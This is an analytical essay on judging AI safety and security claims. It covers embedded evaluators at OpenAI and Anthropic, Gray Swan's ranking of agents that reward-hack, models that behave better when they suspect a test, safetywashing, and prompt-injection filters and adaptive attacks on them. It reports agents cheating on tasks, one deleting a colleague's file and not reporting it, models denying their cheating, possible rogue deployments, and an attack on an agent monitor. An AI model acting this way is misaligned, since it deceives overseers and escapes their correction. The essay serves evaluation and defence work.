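The other two are METR, which also works with OpenAI, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but the public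 would learn less from it than from an audit.

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

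Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about these limits and describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The restriction on internal models is the most serious because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will at least see them.

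Payment is less of a problem here than in ordinary product testing, where vendors usually pay the laboratory. METR took no money from Anthropic for its first assessment, only free use of the models, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace. However, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unrestricted donations from employees of Anthropic made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and those from employees of OpenAI another 6%. The donors may well want tough evaluations, but an evaluator could find it hard to offend the staff of two companies who provide more than a third of its income.

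In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank can't withdraw its government supervisor's access, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used bank supervision as a precedent.

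### METR's findings and redactions

METR appears willing to contradict the developers it reviews. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim of very low risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

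METR has also run something close to an adaptive test of a developer's safeguards. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

The first report under Anthropic's new arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews over eleven weeks and studied internal data on computing, staff and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

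Part of that estimate comes from an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Readers can at least see how much the result depends on which developers' models are included.

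Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would give the same one. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Redaction had been a much smaller issue a year earlier. METR's Lucas Sato said that its 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions. The change probably has more to do with access than with growing secrecy, since an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models has much more to redact than one who sees only a finished model.

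Companies can also influence a report before anyone redacts it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared internal models and data. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

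OpenAI's new scheme does not appear to have produced any reports yet. Transluce's six weeks were due to start only in early December.

### Gray Swan's ranking of agents that cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison between companies on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from 17 benchmarks, including one for "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

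The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each version of a scenario runs five times. Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. It has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
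| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large gaps between models are more reliable than the small ones. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add at most four percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 3.3 points worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a single scenario in which Claude nearly always cheats could explain the whole difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, which means it cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so a few unlucky choices of task can't explain its result.

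The ranking also depends on the kind of task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. So 0.8% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent will cheat on a buyer's own work.

Gray Swan has business reasons to be careful with its customers and to publish alarming results. It sells security testing and protection for AI systems, and developers including Anthropic have used its tests in their system cards. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. OpenAI's models later came first in Gray Swan's ranking. The connection is not evidence that anyone adjusted the scores, and OpenAI may well have the most honest agents, but press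 reports that call the tracker independent should mention it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Astra really gets 0.8%, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Anyone can reuse the published data, but nobody else can rerun the test. Gray Swan could fix much of this by letting a second laboratory run the private items.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, highlights the headline's further claim that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Anthropic research from August, cited by InternetUA, offers some support for this, as models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But the tracker measures only the cheating.

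### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use, but a model may behave better than usual if it detects signs that it is being tested.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of the runs. It cheats at rate *a* when it is suspicious and at rate *b* when it is not. The tester then measures:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the model treats 96% of evaluation runs as possible tests, never cheats in those and cheats in half of the others, the measured cheating rate is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%. In real use, where nothing suggests a test, it would cheat half the time.

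The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This may not have changed the model's behaviour. Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. For example, an agent that decides nothing in a cybersecurity exercise is real may break rules that it would respect in a real company.

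The obvious check is to compare runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't. When it voices suspicion in 96% of runs, few are left for comparison, and a model can also be suspicious without writing it down. In 2025 Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases. This method requires access to the model's internals, which is one of the best arguments for putting evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators can also search records of real use, where the model is not being tested. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI by checking whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use.

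### Safetywashing

Even an honestly reported result may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that developers used as evidence of safety measured something separate from general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

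Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely tracked models' general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, for example, because they knew more about weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report how strongly its scores correlate with capability.

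A close correlation makes a result poor evidence that a company spends more effort on safety than its rivals. The result can still have value, because people are better off with a truthful model even if the truthfulness came from its size.

Gray Swan's ranking may also partly reflect capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most capable models, took the first seven places, and a more capable agent may cheat less simply because it can do the task properly. Gray Swan already uses capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis on its site, so it could easily publish how those scores correlate with its ranking.

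Since 2024 some developers and evaluators have moved from benchmark scores towards specific claims. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under these principles, the developer should state which risks and conditions the claim covers and the assumptions behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims. One of the claims Apollo will check at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, which a company can't ensure just by building a bigger model.

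### From Anthropic's framework to California law

Like the advice of security vendors, developers' safety commitments have started to become requirements. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to adding stronger protections as its models reached certain levels of ability. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of such policies and explained why it found them promising.

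At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments to publish similar frameworks. By February 2025, companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published policies, according to METR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asked developers of the most advanced models to write a safety and security framework and follow it. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

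California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it from January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it formalised what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. The idea of such frameworks did start in the industry, but several companies had similar ones by then, so legislators did not necessarily copy Anthropic's.

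This was faster than the 11 years zero trust took. Nobody had shown that companies with a framework cause less harm than those without one, but legislators still had a good reason to act, because outsiders can hold a company to a published promise. However, SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and change them, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach that view only because Anthropic shared private evidence with it. A regulator with only the published version would have had much less evidence.

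## How to grade a security or alignment claim

A single document can make one claim with strong evidence and another with none. Databricks was right that an agent should have only its user's permissions, but it gave no figures showing that its guidelines as a whole make customers safer. Grading each claim separately is therefore better than deciding whether to trust a document or the company behind it.

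### The procedure

Suppose the hospital wants a filter for its CV-scoring program, and a vendor promises that the filter "stops 99% of prompt injections". The hospital's security manager could check this in six steps:

1. State the exact claim. The manager needs to know which attacks the vendor counted, which version of the filter it tested and what "stops" means. Flagging a CV for review is different from preventing an interview. In alignment, "the model does not deceive users" might only mean that testers noticed no lies in 300 conversations.
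2. Find the first source. The vendor may be quoting a brochure that quotes a benchmark. Numbers often lose their sample size and date along the way, as HiddenLayer's 77% did, so the manager should follow the references back to whoever ran the test.
3. Identify who gains. This includes the author's employer, whoever paid for the work and anyone who sells the remedy. An interest is a reason to check more carefully, but the claim may still be true.
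4. Name the kind of evidence and compare it with the claim. It could be a demonstration, a count, a fixed or adaptive test, a comparison of harm in real use, an expert vote or an argument from how the system works. A demonstration can prove that an attack is possible, but not that a filter stops it.
5. Ask what result would have counted against the claim. If the vendor would treat few breaches as proof that the filter works and many breaches as proof that everyone needs it, the number of breaches is no evidence either way.
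6. Look for independent repetition. The most convincing kind comes from someone who has no stake in the result and chose different attacks. Ten documents that quote one test still amount to one test.

This order saves time because many claims fail early. If nobody can produce the survey behind a figure, the grader doesn't need to calculate its margin of error.

Independent repetition also depends on whether outsiders can report the failures they find. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws. Of the policies that addressed each problem, 71% put prompt injection in scope, but only 27% included jailbreaks and 17% included made-up answers. Vendors have some excuse, since engineers can't simply patch a model's tendency to make things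 up. But if a vendor says nobody has reported a jailbreak, that may be because it doesn't accept such reports.

### Two checklists for grey literature

One existing checklist for judging grey literature is the *AACODS Checklist* (2010) by Jess Tyndall of Flinders University. Its name comes from its six headings: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Under accuracy, Tyndall asks whether a document states a method and follows it, and tells readers of secondary material to check the original. Tyndall also advises appraising unpublished studies and trials with the same tools as published ones. A vendor's product test is an experiment, so a hospital should judge it as one and use AACODS mainly for documents that offer expert opinion.

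*Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) offers a checklist for software engineering with 20 questions, each worth up to one point, and suggests that reviewers could exclude sources scoring below 10. One question covers vested interests, such as a comparison of tools by employees of one of the toolmakers. The paper also advises reviewers to record where in a source they found each piece of data, which makes the second step of the procedure much easier for the next person.

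The checklist scores white papers too high. A document loses one point for a vested interest, but a white paper gains one for its format, because Garousi and colleagues put white papers in their most credible tier, with books and government reports. Blog posts get no points for format. A vendor's white paper could have a vested interest and conclusions that its data don't support, and still score 18 out of 20. The researchers tried the checklist on five documents, including a consultancy's white paper about choosing which software tests to automate. They recorded no vested interest and gave the paper 16.

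Neither checklist covers attackers who adapt to a defence. A laboratory with a good reputation could publish a recent test of a filter, describe its method clearly and satisfy most of Tyndall's questions, even if it used only attacks that the vendor had prepared for. For AI security, both lists need three more questions: who chose the attacks, whether the testers knew how the defence worked, and how long they could keep trying.

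Influential sources also score higher on both checklists. Tyndall asks whether others cite the author, and Garousi and colleagues count citations, links, shares and page views. But popularity can be a drawback for a defence, because attackers gain most from learning to beat the filter that everyone uses. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reported more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list within 48 hours. The downloads show strong demand for the list, but they are not evidence that it ranks the risks correctly.

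### Three calculations

A filter that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of honest prompts sounds excellent. Suppose it checks a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks:

real alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ 10,098 ≈ 1%

If someone at the hospital spends one minute on each alarm, finding 99 attacks will take 168 hours, and they will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If the filter blocks prompts automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but 9,999 legitimate prompts are blocked.

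When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate screens 100 attacks and a million harmless events. It would catch 99 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more attack. A buyer in this position should care more about the false alarm rate, even though the detection rate makes a better advertisement.

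The same filter lets 1% of attacks through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. An applicant who can submit only one CV has a 1% chance, but a public chatbot may face thousands of automated attempts. Blocking an account after five attempts would keep the attacker's chance to about 5%, as long as they can't keep opening new accounts.

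Real attempts are seldom independent. The 63% figure would be too high for someone who sends the same failed message 100 times, because they will probably fail every time, but someone who learns from each failure could do much better.

The last calculation concerns tests that find no failures at all. A system that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 representative tests without a failure about once in 20 tries:

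0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

An alignment team should apply this calculation to claims such as "the agent never sabotaged its task in 300 runs". If customers run the agent a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 sabotaged tasks. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. If the agent behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, 300 clean runs set no reliable limit on how often it will fail in real use.

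### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

A score against a fixed list of attacks is an average over the list. If a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks, a tester who tries them all will report 99%. But an attacker who finds out which ten get through can use only those and succeed nearly every time.

Training a filter on known attacks can make its score even less informative, because the filter may learn their wording without learning to recognise others. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defences, warns that existing defences may lag behind new kinds of prompt for this reason. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a ten percent improvement on a fixed benchmark typically doesn't make a detector measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. Both papers propose new methods, so their authors benefit if the old ones look weak, but adaptive tests support their criticism.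 *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two published defences that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks.

Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap to run, easy to repeat, and can show whether an update has broken something that used to work. A bad result is more informative than a good one, since a filter that misses well-known attacks is unlikely to stop a skilled attacker.

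Adaptive tests can underestimate or overestimate how well a filter would work at the hospital. Testers may know far more about the filter than a job applicant could find out, or they may be inexperienced and give up after a day. The report should therefore describe the testers' skills, what they knew and how long they spent.

### Grading the OWASP ranking and the Databricks framework

OWASP (2026) describes the research behind its latest list as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". A set of 6,639 usable records counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote counted for the rest. The description is fair if it refers only to the research, but readers could easily think the records determined the order.

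*The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post for the vendor Akamai, summarised it in roughly that way eleven days later. One of its key takeaways is that OWASP reordered its priorities based on incident data and deployment trends, but that takeaway doesn't mention the vote.

OWASP kept prompt injection in first place even though the incident records suggested a lower rank, so it is hard to think of a result that would have moved it. OWASP could make next year's ranking easier to test by stating now what it expects to find and agreeing to lower the rank if the prediction fails.

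Someone could try to repeat the ranking with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 incidents on Hugging Face. Each entry lists the matching categories from OWASP's 2025 list and whether the entry is curated, reviewed or automatic. OWASP collected 7,714 records, which is very close to the dataset's total, so the two sets may overlap heavily. If they do, a matching result would be only weak confirmation. The dataset also includes research incidents, which a new ranking should separate from real attacks.

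The grades below are for individual claims by OWASP and Databricks:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP: prompt injection is a real weakness | Demonstrations, real cases and an explanation of how models process text | Strong |
| OWASP: prompt injection is the biggest risk | Expert vote; the records point the other way | Expert opinion |
| OWASP: limits on a model reduce the damage when someone fools it | Reasoning about permissions, without a comparison of systems with and without limits | Well reasoned; size of benefit unknown |
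| Databricks: an agent with only its user's permissions can't fetch pay data the user may not see | Follows from how permissions work | Strong, if the company sets them correctly |
| Databricks: its extension adds 35 new risks | The first 15 match OWASP's earlier list | True only if "new" means new to Databricks' own framework |
| Databricks: its guidelines help customers build more secure systems | The company's experience, with no figures | Untested |

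The Databricks document gets one of the best grades for its advice on permissions and one of the worst for its untested claim about results. An overall grade would hide this, and a reader might then reject the good advice or accept the untested claim.

### Grading a product page

Meiri also writes that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tools and limits before they attack, and that detecting this probing early is therefore critical. Akamai sells Firewall for AI, so it gains if readers agree. It is plausible that attackers do this, because knowing what an agent can do helps them plan. But showing that they do it increasingly would take comparable counts from at least two periods. The claim that early detection helps needs separate evidence on how often an alarm about probing came before a real attack. Many honest users also ask a chatbot what it can do, so false alarms could again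 be a problem.

A detection rate is easier to grade because someone can check the number. Suppose a product page advertises "99% detection of prompt injection". From this alone, the manager knows only that the filter caught 99% of some set of attacks. The manager should ask which attacks were in the set, whether the vendor trained the filter on them, what the false alarm rate was, which version of the filter was tested and who tested it.

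A more useful version might read, "Outside testers who knew the design spent two weeks attacking version 4.2. The filter blocked 1,980 of their 2,000 attempts and wrongly blocked 30 of 100,000 ordinary CVs." The detection rate is still 99%, but the false alarm rate is now known to be 0.03%. If a million prompts included 100 attacks, the filter would raise about 300 false alarms and 99 real ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be real. The hospital could also hire someone to repeat the test. The vendor's lawyers may object to this version, because a customer whose own filter performs worse would have a specific claim to dispute.

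### Gray Swan's guide to "snake oil"

A guide to spotting marketing claims can also promote its publisher's products. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) warns buyers about vendors who advertise how much of OWASP's list or MITRE's ATLAS they cover. It then presents Gray Swan's services as the "antidote" to three of the seven signs. The services include a platform where more than 15,000 people try to break AI models and an automated attacker called Shade.

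The main argument is still right. Gray Swan writes that "frameworks give you vocabulary, NOT security", and advises vendors to ask first what a customer's agent can do. A program that only scores CVs and one that can also send invitations may be equally easy to fool, but the second can do more damage. A count of OWASP categories can't show this difference. Readers can check the argument without having to trust Gray Swan.

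The guide also contains good advice on alignment. Buyers should ask what happens when an agent breaks the rules with no attacker involved, for example by deleting a company's recovery files after someone tells it to delete "old files". A vendor that tests only for attacks could miss such failures.

Other parts of the guide are weaker. Gray Swan says supply chain attacks don't apply to companies that use a model through an API (a connection to a model that another company runs). But these companies still install software and connect tools made by others, which attackers can tamper with. The guide also claims that most traditional cybersecurity rules become "secondary concerns" for AI. This fits badly with its own point that risk depends on an agent's access and permissions, since limiting access is among the oldest rules in cybersecurity. Gray Swan sells specialised AI testing, so it benefits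 if buyers think ordinary security measures matter less.

Gray Swan writes that its 15,000 testers "haven't failed yet" to break the latest models. If so, this is good evidence that the models can be broken, but it doesn't show that Gray Swan's defences would stop the same testers.

### What standards bodies and alignment teams could require

Before accepting a recommendation, a standards body could ask for a disclosure of its proposers' interests, a grade for the evidence, the test data and a review date. An alignment team could ask for the same information about each safety claim in a system card.

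Disclosures of interest are most useful beside the recommendations they relate to. Readers can't tell from a list of employers at the back of a document that the person who proposed input filters works for a company that sells them. Putting disclosures beside recommendations takes little effort, but almost everyone who knows the subject has some interest, so readers may learn to skip them. Some volunteers may also prefer not to have their names beside a particular paragraph. The standards body could publish only the type of employer, which would protect volunteers but make smaller conflicts harder to spot.

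The evidence grade could use five labels:

| Label | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in use | Outcomes with and without the control, ideally with random assignment | Phishing training |
| Adaptive test | Attackers who knew the defence and could adjust, with their time and access stated | METR's three-week attack on an AI developer's system for monitoring its agents |
| Fixed test | Results on a stated set of attacks, with false alarms | A filter's score on known prompt injections |
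| Follows from design | An argument from how the system works, with its assumptions written out | Limits on an agent's permissions |
| Expert opinion | A vote or judgement, with a description of who took part | OWASP's ranking |

The label describes the kind of evidence, so the result has to appear next to it. Phishing training would be labelled "tested in use", with a note that it reduced clicks by only 1.7 percentage points in the San Diego trial. The table isn't a strict ranking, because a good argument from design can be more convincing than a high score on a fixed test. The old password expiry rule would have been labelled "follows from design" and would have had to come with a statement that it assumes people choose unrelated new passwords, so researchers would have known what to test.

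Grading all 106 outcomes in NIST's draft profile would take 636 hours if two reviewers each spent three hours on every outcome. That is about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, which seems reasonable for guidance that thousands of organisations may follow but would be a lot for volunteers. A grading body could start with the recommendations that cost the most to follow.

A more serious objection is that managers might ignore anything labelled "expert opinion", including sensible advice that nobody has had time to test. Grades could also favour controls that are easy to test, such as filters, and vendors that can afford the testing. The body should therefore publish its reasons for including each recommendation and pay for some tests itself, especially of measures that nobody sells.

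Publishing test data helps outsiders find mistakes, but it also gives attackers ideas and lets vendors train their products to pass. The body could keep current attacks private, have a second laboratory run them, and publish old attacks after replacing them. AI developers also have some data that would reveal how they build their models or help people misuse those models. They could show this data to outside evaluators instead of publishing it, as Anthropic did with METR.

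The review date should depend on how quickly the advice is likely to go out of date. A recommendation for a particular type of filter might need review every year, or sooner if someone publishes a way around it, while one on permissions could probably last five years. Frequent changes would annoy suppliers whose contracts cite an older edition. A busy committee may also miss its own deadlines. If it does, the recommendation could stay in the document, labelled "review overdue", so that buyers keep useful advice but can see that nobody has checked it recently.
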